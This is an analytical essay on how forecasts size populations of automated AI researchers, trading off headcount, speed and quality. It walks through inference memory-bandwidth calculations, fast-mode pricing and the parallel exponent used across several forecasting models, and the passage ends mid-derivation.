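# Quality, quantity and speed tradeoffs in sizing populations of automated AI researchers

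## The choice between more, faster and better AI researchers

Automated AI research uses AI models to do the work of the people who build them: proposing changes to how a model learns, writing the code for a trial, running it and interpreting the result. Several groups have tried to forecast how much faster AI would progress once models did all of this work. The answer depends partly on how a company divides a limited supply of computer chips among its automated researchers. It can run many researchers, run them at high speed, or run its most capable model even though that model needs more computing power.

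Suppose a company has a fixed budget for automated researchers, enough to run 1,000 copies of its frontier model (its most capable one) at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that language models read and write, and the cost of running a model grows with the number of tokens it handles. The company also owns a weaker model that costs a tenth as much per token, so it could run 10,000 copies of that model at the same speed for the same money. If the hardware permits, it could instead run 1,000 copies of the weaker model, each writing 500 tokens a second.

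Headcount is the number of copies running at once. Serial speed is how fast a single copy thinks, in tokens per second or as a multiple of human speed. Quality is how much research progress a copy makes per unit of thinking, at a given speed and headcount. Headcount times serial speed is the total volume of thinking. In the example, this is 50,000 tokens per second for the frontier model and 500,000 for the weaker one.

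The choice depends on how much of the work can be done in parallel, as well as on volume. Ten thousand copies can fix ten thousand unrelated bugs at once, but when each step of a project depends on the result of the last, most of them have nothing to do. Forecasters discount extra copies using a number called the parallel exponent. Suppose that ten times the headcount is worth only about as much as three times the serial speed. The 1,000 frontier copies are then the better choice if each makes more than about three times as much progress per token as a copy of the weaker model. Without the discount, the break-even point would be ten times.

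### What the chips are for

An AI company divides its chips among several uses. Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model. Inference compute runs the finished model, for customers or for research. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, for instance in small trial training runs.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that at the end of 2027 a leading AI company would use 20% of its computing power for training runs, 35% for research experiments and 6% for running automated researchers, with most of the rest going to generating training data and serving customers. The 6% would equal about a million H100s, the Nvidia processor that was standard in 2023 and 2024. Dean deliberately kept this share low, reasoning that a larger one would give the company plenty of research labour but too little computing power for experiments. Extra copies of an automated researcher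 use chips that could otherwise run experiments, and they leave more researchers sharing the experiments that remain.

Forecasters mostly compare models of different ability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a company trains on twice as many chips as before, with methods that need only a fifth of the computing power to reach the same result, its effective compute rises tenfold. Its new model should perform as well as one trained with the old methods on ten times the original number of chips. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, or OOM, so three OOMs are a factor of 1,000.

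### Bostrom's three forms

The division into speed, numbers and quality comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerns minds far beyond the human level. Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds. Adding more minds or organising them better improves it, and it is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. Bostrom thought each form would be especially good at different tasks. He also expected that any one of them could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things.

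In her notes on the chapter, Grace argued that one fast mind can generally do whatever a group can. A group matches the fast mind only if the task can be split into parts and done in parallel. Its members also lose time communicating, and each takes longer to finish a part than the fast mind would. Grace considered the group's varied knowledge and approaches a possible exception, but answered that a fast mind could try varied approaches at different times. In her example of finding a fact on the internet, a person running at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a bit sooner than one. She gave no comparable figure for quality because it is not obvious what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

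### One improvement, several uses

Forecasts of automated research still need such a figure, because a company can use a single advance in algorithms to get more, faster or better researchers. Suppose its researchers find a training method that reaches a given ability with half the computing power. The company can train a smaller model that is as capable as its current one but needs less computing power to run, and then run more copies. It can keep the number of copies the same and run the smaller model faster. Or it can use as much computing power for training as before and get a more capable model.

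Some of the improvement also has to go into shortening training runs, because the time it takes to train each new model becomes a bottleneck as research speeds up. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, models this effect. A forecast of progress in OOMs is therefore not enough to work out the resulting workforce without an assumption about how the company would divide the gains.

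### Five forecasts

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, presented in a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, derives the pace of AI progress from spending on training, hardware research and software research. It includes the period of partial automation, when AI can do some research tasks and humans still do the rest.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within a single year. Its supplements include Dean's projections and a separate forecast of how long AI would take to get from each research milestone to the next.

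Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 paper covers only the period after full automation, with the company's stock of chips held constant. They estimate a chance of about 60% that better software alone would then compress more than three years of AI progress into one year.

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt started from a median guess of six orders of magnitude of progress in the first year after full automation and asked what workforce that progress would produce.

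The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model covers progress from today's partial automation to superintelligence. It treats coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing, designing and learning from experiments.

Dean and Greenblatt explicitly choose a split between more, faster and better AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden state a split at the outset and then make it part of a parameter. The other two models represent the split only through parameters.

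| Forecast | Headcount and speed | Where quality enters |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | One total of AI labour | The share of tasks that AI can perform |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (April 2025) | Explicit, in Dean's supplement | Milestones, such as a superhuman coder |
| Forethought (August 2025) | Explicit at the start, then one total | An equivalent number of extra copies |
| Redwood Research (2025) | Explicit | Standard deviations of human skill |
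| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | One total of coding labour | Research taste, with its own parameters |

Dean's choice is the simplest. With a thousand of the specialised inference chips that Dean expected to exist in 2027, a company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Dean guessed that the company would value headcount and speed about equally. For the full early-2027 budget of around 4,000 such chips, Dean therefore estimated 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, roughly 20 times human thinking speed. The calculation leaves out the trade between a frontier model and a cheaper one because it uses a single model of 10 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), although Dean expected the company to run models in a range of sizes.

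Greenblatt's split does include quality. Each OOM of effective compute gives three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. The standard deviation here is that of ability among human professionals in a field, so a person one standard deviation above the median is better than about 84% of them. The volume of thinking grows 3.75-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, and quality accounts for the rest. Greenblatt began with 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist. Six OOMs later there would be some 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, all far better than any human researcher.

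Greenblatt called this division plausible but possibly not the best. The essay also gives two reasons a company would not focus only on quality. Some work benefits from parallel effort and gains little from greater intelligence. A company that wants to develop several generations of models in a year also needs short training runs, which favour smaller, faster models.

Davidson and Houlden observed that "full automation" leaves the amount of research labour largely open, since a company might replace each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million far better ones. They therefore stipulated that under ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Every system is as capable as that researcher and thinks 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the original labour.

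After that starting point, Davidson and Houlden track one number, the level of software. They count software as doubling when an improvement is as useful as doubling the number of parallel copies, whether it makes the models cheaper, faster or smarter. To compare better models with more copies, they treat one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of the number of copies. Forethought calls the assumptions behind this conversion speculative. To describe the resulting workforce, Davidson and Houlden borrowed Greenblatt's split, in which an increase of six orders of magnitude turns 30,000 AIs at 30 times human speed into 30 million at 120 times human speed.

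In Davidson's earlier model, more effective compute lets AI perform a larger share of tasks. Quality is therefore represented by the range of tasks AI can do, with no separate parameter for how well a copy does a task it can already do. The AI Futures Model takes the opposite approach. Its developers consider the number of parallel workers a much less natural unit than research taste, and they expect better taste to drive most of any self-reinforcing acceleration. The model's assumptions are harder to see at a glance. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, counts 33 parameters in the model and proposes an alternative with eight.

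Dean and Greenblatt both present their splits as guesses, and a reader who disagrees can substitute other numbers and recalculate. This is harder with the merged parameters. Two people could agree on Davidson and Houlden's forecast of total progress while one pictured very many ordinary researchers and the other a small group of brilliant ones. That difference matters once experiments are in short supply.

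### Revisions during 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in April, August and November 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The dates moved mainly because coding agents had improved faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland expected. The parameters for what happens after full automation barely changed.

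In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) began to estimate the date of full coding automation from company revenue and from how much AI already speeds up programmers, as well as from the length of coding tasks AI can complete. They also added the time it takes to retrain a model on improved methods, which made the fastest scenarios less likely. Lifland raised two settings that bear directly on quality. One is how quickly AI research taste improves, and the other is the value of a top researcher's taste relative to a median researcher's, which went from 3.7 times to 4 times.

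By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Using this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the research speedup from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They all now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

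On most other measures, progress has been slower than in the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress was at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. Greenblatt's figure for the starting workforce and Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of an eightfold speedup in software progress when ASARA first arrives both date from 2025, before METR's measurement.

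## How an inference budget becomes a number of copies at a given speed

Dean's population figures, such as 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, come from a calculation about computer memory. It uses only a few quantities, so readers can redo it for other chips and models.

### Why memory limits how fast a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must reload the model's weights (its parameters) from nearby memory into their arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data can move from memory to those units, in terabytes per second (TB/s).

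Reading a prompt is easier than writing a response because all the prompt's tokens already exist, so the hardware can process thousands of them each time it loads the weights. Engineers call the reading stage prefill and the writing stage decode. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) finds that arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, while bandwidth limits the speed of decode.

An H100 can read 3.3 TB/s from memory and perform about a million billion operations a second (Erdil 2025, *Inference economics of language models*). Llama 3 8B, a small open model, takes up 16 gigabytes (GB). Reading it once takes nearly 5 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.016 milliseconds, so during decode a chip that serves a single copy spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

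Batching uses that idle time. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token for many copies at once. On an H100, about 300 copies can share each read before the arithmetic takes as long as the read does.

Each copy works on its own text, so it needs its own key-value cache. The cache stores intermediate results for every token the copy has read or written so far, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text each time it adds a token. The chip must read a copy's entire cache for every token that copy writes. The caches also take up memory, which limits the number of copies a chip can hold.

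A bigger batch produces more tokens in total, but each copy waits longer for its next one. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, compares choosing a batch size to choosing between a city bus and a race car. The bus is slow but cheap per passenger, while the car is fast but carries only one or two people at great expense.

### The formula and its two extremes

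These pieces fit into one line:

s = gB / (W + bK)

Here s is the speed of each copy in tokens per second. The chips work in groups that each hold one set of weights, and g is the number of chips in a group. B is the bandwidth of one chip, W is the size of the weights, b is the batch size (the number of copies a group serves at once) and K is the size of one copy's cache. The numerator is the amount of data a group can read per second, and the denominator is the amount it must read to generate one token for every copy in the batch.

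Dean stored the 10 trillion parameters at 4 bits each, so the weights take up 5 TB. Each inference chip has 720 TB/s of bandwidth and 17.8 TB of memory. It has as much silicon as 60 H100s, which makes it closer to a server than to an ordinary chip. After the weights and an allowance for other uses, 11 TB remains for caches. Dean fitted 440 copies into that space, each with 20,000 tokens of text, so each copy's cache, K, is 25 GB.

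The company can run the most copies if each of its 1,000 chips works alone on a full batch of 440 copies. To write one token for every copy in its batch, a chip reads 5 TB of weights and a total of 11 TB of caches. At 720 TB/s it does this 45 times a second, so the company has 440,000 copies, each running at 45 tokens a second.

To make the copies fast, Dean put the chips in groups of ten and cut the batch to 10. Each group now reads only 5.25 TB per step, at 7,200 TB/s, so each copy generates about 1,370 tokens a second, or 1,350 with Dean's rounding. But there are only 1,000 copies. They are 30 times faster but 440 times fewer, so total output falls about 15-fold, from 19.8 million tokens a second to 1.35 million.

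The small batch causes all of this loss. With 1,000 chips, the number of copies is 1,000b/g, and multiplying that by the speed gives a total output of 1,000bB / (W + bK), which doesn't depend on the group size g. According to the formula, a company that keeps its batch size fixed can use larger groups to run fewer, faster copies without losing total output. Groups of ten with batches of 440 would run 44,000 copies at 450 tokens a second, with the same total output as the slowest arrangement. In a batch of 10, however, weights make up 95% of what the chips read, and only ten copies share them.

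Near the maximum speed, running each copy faster means running far fewer copies. Groups of ten with batches of 100 would run 10,000 copies at 960 tokens a second. Moving from there to Dean's fast extreme would make each copy about 40% faster but cut the number of copies by 90%.

At intermediate speeds, the formula gives more copies than a straight line between Dean's two extremes. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, that line passes through about 24,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The formula gives 75,000 copies at that speed, with groups of four chips and batches of 300. Four thousand chips would run four times as many, or 300,000, which is Dean's figure for early 2027.

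### The forecast for 2027

Dean extended the estimate through 2027, keeping the 6% share for automated researchers throughout. The last row below multiplies copies by speed.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Model size (parameters) | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 5 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
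| Tokens per second per copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Total tokens per second | 69 million | 116 million | 180 million | 258 million |

The number of chips grows 2.5-fold over the year, and total output grows 3.7-fold. The model shrinks because Dean expected better algorithms to fit more ability into fewer parameters. Assuming 25 GB caches throughout, groups of six and batches of 360 to 400 reproduce the last three columns almost exactly.

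The summary at the top of the same forecast instead projects about a million copies by the end of 2027, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second, on the same 6% of the company's computing power. Five hundred words is roughly 650 tokens, so the copies would together generate about 650 million tokens a second, two and a half times the figure in the table. Shrinking the model further would not close the gap, because with 25 GB caches, 10,000 chips could generate at most 288 million tokens a second even if the weights took up no space. Only the table follows from the calculation, so it is the better guide to what Dean's assumptions imply.

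### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only memory reads, but at large batch sizes arithmetic becomes a limit too. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion operations per token. At Dean's slow extreme, each chip writes 19,800 tokens a second, which takes about 400 quadrillion operations a second. Dean rated the chip as equal to 100 H100s, which together can do a quarter of that at 16-bit precision. The chip could reach the required rate only if it ran four times faster at 4-bit precision and was fully used at all times.

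Real systems fall well short of their chips' rated performance. Epoch AI fitted its own model of inference to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips. The chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth, and each token took another 5 milliseconds even in small batches. For Dean's early-2027 arrangement, the lower bandwidth and the delay would cut the speed from 230 tokens a second to about 50.

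Speculative decoding, which Dean's calculation omits, would recover much of the lost speed. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates a roughly threefold speedup when bandwidth is the limit, which would bring the 300,000 copies to around 150 tokens a second each. A company with its own chips and software might do better than these benchmark runs.

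Communication between chips matters most at high speeds. Chips in a group must exchange partial results several times in each layer of the model, and each exchange takes microseconds. Erdil shows that beyond a certain group size, adding chips makes the model slower, however much the company is willing to spend. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, the top speed is 122 tokens a second, reached with 48 H100s. Erdil also notes that Groq's specialised inference chips have up to 24 times the bandwidth of an H100 but run models only two to three times faster.

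More recent tests also show speeds well below what bandwidth alone would allow. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculate that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough bandwidth to run the open model GLM-5 at about 3,000 tokens a second for one user. The fastest conventional set-up in its August 2026 data reached 256. TileRT, software that keeps a single program running on the chips instead of launching thousands of small ones, reached 494 at a higher numerical precision, but could serve only one request per server at a time. Dean's figure of 1,350 tokens a second is for a far larger model and explicitly assumes that links between the ten chips cause no delay. It looks out of reach on current evidence. The middle of the curve is less affected by this shortfall.

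Latency also affects how much speed a company gains from using a smaller model. Erdil finds that top speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters, at least for models that use all their parameters on every token. A model a tenth the size should therefore run about three times as fast. Google's PaLM models, for example, took 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

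The remaining uncertainty is the size of the cache, which grows with the length of the text. Dean allowed 20,000 tokens per copy. SemiAnalysis has since built a benchmark from real coding-agent sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens. At that length, each of Dean's caches would take up 175 GB, and 1,000 chips would hold about 63,000 copies instead of 440,000.

However, newer models need much less cache per token. Dean's figures imply 1.25 megabytes per token, while Erdil estimates about 0.36 megabytes for the 2024 model Mistral Large 2 and about 0.06 for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its cache. The comparison is rough because both models are much smaller than Dean's, but compression could offset much or all of the effect of longer texts.

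### From tokens per second to human speed

Converting tokens per second into a multiple of human speed requires an estimate of how fast people think. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* uses 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or 8.3 a second. On that baseline, a copy at 45 tokens a second thinks 5 times as fast as a person, one at 230 about 28 times, and one at 1,350 about 160 times. Dean's summary implies that people think faster, at 10 words a second, so 230 tokens a second would be about 17 times human speed. The choice of baseline also explains part of the mismatch in Dean's forecast. On Epoch AI's baseline, the 430 tokens a second in the table for late 2027 is about 50 times human speed, as in the summary, although the headcounts still disagree.

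Comparing thinking speeds assumes that a model needs as many tokens as a person for the same task. Epoch AI also counted the tokens that tasks take. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A copy running at 230 tokens a second writes about 830,000 tokens an hour, so by this measure it would do roughly 0.8 to 8 hours of human work in that time. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI's hardware could match 7 million human workers on tasks that AI can already do, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million.

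Greenblatt's 50 times human speed, in the Redwood Research essay, covers more than thinking speed. It is the product of four guesses:

- 3 for working all hours without tiring
- 5 for raw speed
- 2 for better coordination
- 2 for spending more or less computation as a problem requires, or switching to a cheaper and faster model

The product is 60, which Greenblatt rounded down to 50, partly out of concern that it was too high. Only the factor of 5, for raw speed, is directly comparable with Dean's figure of about 20, so Greenblatt's copies have about a quarter of the raw speed of Dean's. If the other three factors were applied to Dean's copies as well, they would work at 240 times human speed. On Epoch AI's baseline, a factor of 5 means roughly 42 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial service in 2026. Epoch AI's spot checks in May found 30 to 35 tokens a second for GPT-5.5,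 40 to 45 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50 to 60 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### How much capacity exists in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia systems could generate. It counted about 48,000 racks of GB200 and GB300 chips, each with 72 chips, and assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model. Kimi has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them per token. The racks could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input, about the average for coding agents, the total fell to 6 billion, and with 128,000 it fell to 500 million.

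Each of these racks has 576 TB/s of bandwidth, fairly close to the 720 TB/s of the chip Dean imagined. Five thousand racks would match the bandwidth of Dean's budget for early 2027. Running Kimi on requests of 25,000 tokens, they would generate about 625 million tokens a second, nine times Dean's total, but with a model a tenth the size of the one Dean assumed. On requests of 128,000 tokens, they would generate about 52 million tokens a second, less than Dean's 69 million.

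The low figure is probably too pessimistic for research agents. Epoch AI treated each request as new, so the chips process all 128,000 tokens of input to write 1,000. An agent on a long task mostly adds to text the system has already processed. In the coding sessions SemiAnalysis collected, stored results could in principle cover a median of 99.2% of the input.

Dean's projection of the overall chip supply has held up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, after quadrupling its computing power in each of the two previous years. One more quadrupling would bring it to 7 million, Dean's figure for the leading company in the first quarter of 2027. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest for serving its products.

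The number of agents running is much lower than in the forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. That is about one agent running round the clock per researcher, compared with 30 copies in Forethought's ASARA. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on inference at public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

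Compute used to run automated researchers can't also serve customers. Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grew 3.4-fold, and it expects this gap to raise the price of using large models.

### What speed costs in practice

AI companies now sell a "fast mode" that runs the same model faster at a higher price per token. Outsiders can use that price to estimate roughly how many copies a company gives up by running each one faster.

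On 7 February 2026 Anthropic began offering Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5 times its normal speed for six times the price, as Willison (2026) recorded in *Claude*. Output at the faster speed cost $150 per million tokens instead of $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. By November Anthropic was charging only double for faster output. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists output at $40 per million tokens, or $80 for a version up to 2.5 times faster. OpenAI also charges double. Its *GPT-6 Astra* gives a standard output price of $50, and *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*, from Vercel, which resells access to the model, gives $100.

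A faster copy also uses more tokens per second, so its hourly cost rises by a factor of the price multiple times the speed multiple. In February, a budget that paid for 1,000 standard copies of Opus 4.6 would have paid for 67 fast ones. In November, a budget that paid for 1,000 standard copies of Fable 5.2 would have paid for 200 fast ones.

SemiAnalysis measured the tradeoff between speed per user and total output on Nvidia chips. In one configuration, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The table lists these cases alongside Dean's two extremes.

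| Case | Gain in speed per copy | Total output falls to | Copies fall to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's slow and fast extremes | 30 times | 1/15 | 1/440 |
| SemiAnalysis test, August 2026 | 10 times | 1/30 | 1/300 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode, February 2026 | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1/15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode, November 2026 | Up to 2.5 times | 1/2 | 1/5 |

Raising speed reduced output far more in the SemiAnalysis test than in Dean's calculation, with a third of the speed gain and twice the output loss. The fast modes cover only a modest rise in speed, over which output should fall more gradually. If the loss were spread evenly over Dean's range, a 2.5-fold gain in speed would leave about a fifth of the copies, as the Fable 5.2 price implies.

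Prices are an imperfect measure of cost. SemiAnalysis suspects that fast modes carry higher profit margins, which a company running its own models would not pay. It is also not public how much of the fall in the premium between February and November came from lower serving costs.

The companies have not explained how their fast modes work, but they probably use smaller batches. *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026) argues that the fast modes use no special hardware. The blogger Goedecke reached the same conclusion about Anthropic's service, but thought that OpenAI's early version ran on chips from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer with built-in memory.

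The speeds on sale are still below those in the forecast. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* guarantees enterprise customers more than 80 tokens a second on GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model in July 2026, though typical speeds may be higher. Dean forecasts an average of almost three times the guaranteed speed across 300,000 copies in early 2027.

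## How models discount extra copies against faster ones

A company that wants faster copies has to run fewer of them. To judge which arrangement produces more research, forecasters combine headcount and speed into a single measure of research labour:

L = N^λ × s

N is the number of copies, s is the speed of each one, and λ is the parallel exponent. At λ = 1, ten times as many copies are worth as much as ten times the speed. At λ = 0.5, they are worth about 3.2 times the speed (the square root of 10). At λ = 0, the extra copies would add nothing.

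The same formula gives the value of speed when the total volume of thinking is fixed. If V is the total number of tokens per second, then N = V/s and labour equals V^λ × s^(1−λ). If a company switches to half as many copies, each twice as fast, its research labour grows by a factor of 2^(1−λ), which is 1.41 at λ = 0.5.

Greenblatt used this version in early 2025 to estimate how much research labour a better algorithm provides, leaving aside any gain in quality. Greenblatt guessed that the work needed to double training efficiency could instead cut the cost of running a model of a given ability by a factor of 2.4. Speed would rise with the cube root of that factor. Together, the lower cost and higher speed would exactly double the company's research labour at λ = 0.7 and increase it by 68% at λ = 0.4.

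### Why extra copies are worth less

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that doubling the inputs to research does not guarantee double the output. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least double its output, because it can do everything twice. But two research teams that discover the same algorithm are no more useful than one. Trammell concludes that extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

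Duplication is likely when researchers choose their projects independently. Gabrovski (2017), in *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth*, models firms that do this and finds that they leave some possible innovations undeveloped. For example, if 1,000 copies each pick at random from 1,000 equally promising projects, they will cover about 632 of them. Ten times as many copies would cover nearly all 1,000, an increase of only 58%, which is equivalent to λ = 0.2. But going from 100 copies to 1,000 would multiply the number of projects covered by 6.6, equivalent to λ = 0.82. The exponent falls as the number of copies grows relative to the number of worthwhile projects.

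A shared list of projects would prevent this kind of duplication, but coordination also takes effort, because copies have to read one another's results, decide who should work on what, and combine their work.

Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones. If a tenth of the work in a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast as one copy would. A faster copy also gets through the sequential steps sooner if they consist of thinking. But a training run consists partly of computations that depend on earlier ones, and Trammell notes that only technological advances such as faster chips can shorten it. The formula counts speed without a discount, which overstates the benefit of speed if copies spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

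Davidson argued in a discussion of the 2023 compute-centric model that evidence from human research may overstate the discount for AI. As a field grows, salaries rise and the average ability of its researchers falls. Both make extra spending look less productive, but neither results from working in parallel. Each new copy of an AI model is as capable as the last, so Davidson expected a smaller discount for AI.

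### The values in use

Davidson's 2023 model set λ at 0.7, and Greenblatt adopted that figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 in a model of technological progress across the whole economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses 0.5, which it applies only to coding labour.

Davidson's estimate has moved both down and up since 2023. In an online discussion with Greenblatt in early 2025, Davidson gave a median of 0.4 and added that Tamay Besiroglu, whose estimates of the returns to research underlie much of Forethought's work, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2. Davidson and Houlden used 0.6 in their August 2025 paper.

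| Forecaster or model | λ | Speed gain that 10 times the copies are worth | Speed gain that 1,000 times the copies are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | 0.75 | 5.6 times | 178 times |
| Davidson (2023) and Greenblatt | 0.7 | 5.0 times | 126 times |
| Davidson and Houlden (August 2025) | 0.6 | 4.0 times | 63 times |
| AI Futures Model, coding labour only | 0.5 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
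| Davidson (early 2025) | 0.4 | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Low value attributed to Besiroglu | 0.2 | 1.6 times | 4 times |

The differences are modest for a tenfold increase in headcount but very large for a thousandfold one. Little evidence supports any of the values. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about λ, and Davidson said much the same to Greenblatt.

Historical data can't easily settle the value of λ. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows tenfold while the rate of progress stays the same. The newcomers may have duplicated one another's work, which would mean a low λ, or new ideas may have become much harder to find, in which case λ could be high. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues formally that because the level of technology has no natural unit, data on past growth determine λ only in combination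 with the other parameters. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see what happens when headcount changes suddenly, before ideas have had time to get harder to find.

A lower λ can make a forecast less conservative. Greenblatt estimated that the quality-adjusted workforce developing large language models had been doubling every year. Doubling the workforce is equivalent to making it work 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only 1.3 times as fast if λ is 0.4. Algorithms improved by the same amount whichever value is assumed, so the lower value implies that each unit of labour achieved more. Automated researchers can also gain speed, which λ does not discount. Davidson therefore thought that a lower λ made self-sustaining acceleration slightly more likely.

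### From one researcher to thousands

Greenblatt objected that an exponent of 0.4 had an absurd consequence. If it held all the way down to one person, 1,000 researchers of average skill at OpenAI would achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. At 0.2, one researcher working four times as fast would match them.

But Greenblatt found 0.4 quite plausible for a change at the margin. That value implies that 1,000 researchers are worth about as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is much easier to believe. Greenblatt's own median was about 0.55 for the changes in headcount a company is likely to face. Greenblatt also suspected that Davidson's lower number included the effect of scarce experiment compute, in which case the two figures would measure different things.

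Both judgements can be right if λ falls as the workforce grows. Suppose λ is 0.9 between one researcher and 10, 0.7 between 10 and 100, and 0.4 between 100 and 1,000. Then 1,000 researchers are worth one researcher working at 100 times normal speed, although the last tenfold increase in their number was worth only a 2.5-fold increase in speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that λ could fall in this way because a growing population of AI researchers takes on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to split up.

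This matters for forecasts of automated research because they involve workforces far larger than any existing team. Davidson and Houlden's example replaces 1,000 human researchers with 30,000 copies, and Greenblatt's projection ends with about 20 million. A value that fits human teams of a few hundred is probably too high for these workforces, unless AI systems are much better than people at working together.

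A fixed exponent also implies that enough copies can always make up for any shortfall. At λ = 0.4, for example, it takes 100,000 copies to match one copy that runs 100 times as fast. Tadepalli criticises standard growth models for implying that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of labour available for those tasks, so extra copies can't do tasks that are beyond the AI's abilities.

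### Applying the discount to Dean's forecast

Dean's two extreme arrangements show how much the choice of λ can matter. The fast one has 30 times the speed of the slow one but 1/440 as many copies. They produce equal research labour when 440^λ = 30, or λ = 0.56. The company should prefer the fast copies below that value and the slow ones above it, and the values of λ in use fall on both sides.

Dean did not make this comparison. This result and those below are new calculations from Dean's inputs, and they leave out the time chips take to communicate with each other.

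A company does not have to choose an extreme. It can look for the batch size that gives the most labour. In the bandwidth formula, C chips in groups of g serve N = Cb/g copies, where b is the batch size. Each copy runs at s = gB/(W + bK), where B is the bandwidth of one chip, W the size of the weights and K the size of one copy's cache. Substituting both into L = N^λ × s gives:

L = C^λ × B × g^(1−λ) × b^λ / (W + bK)

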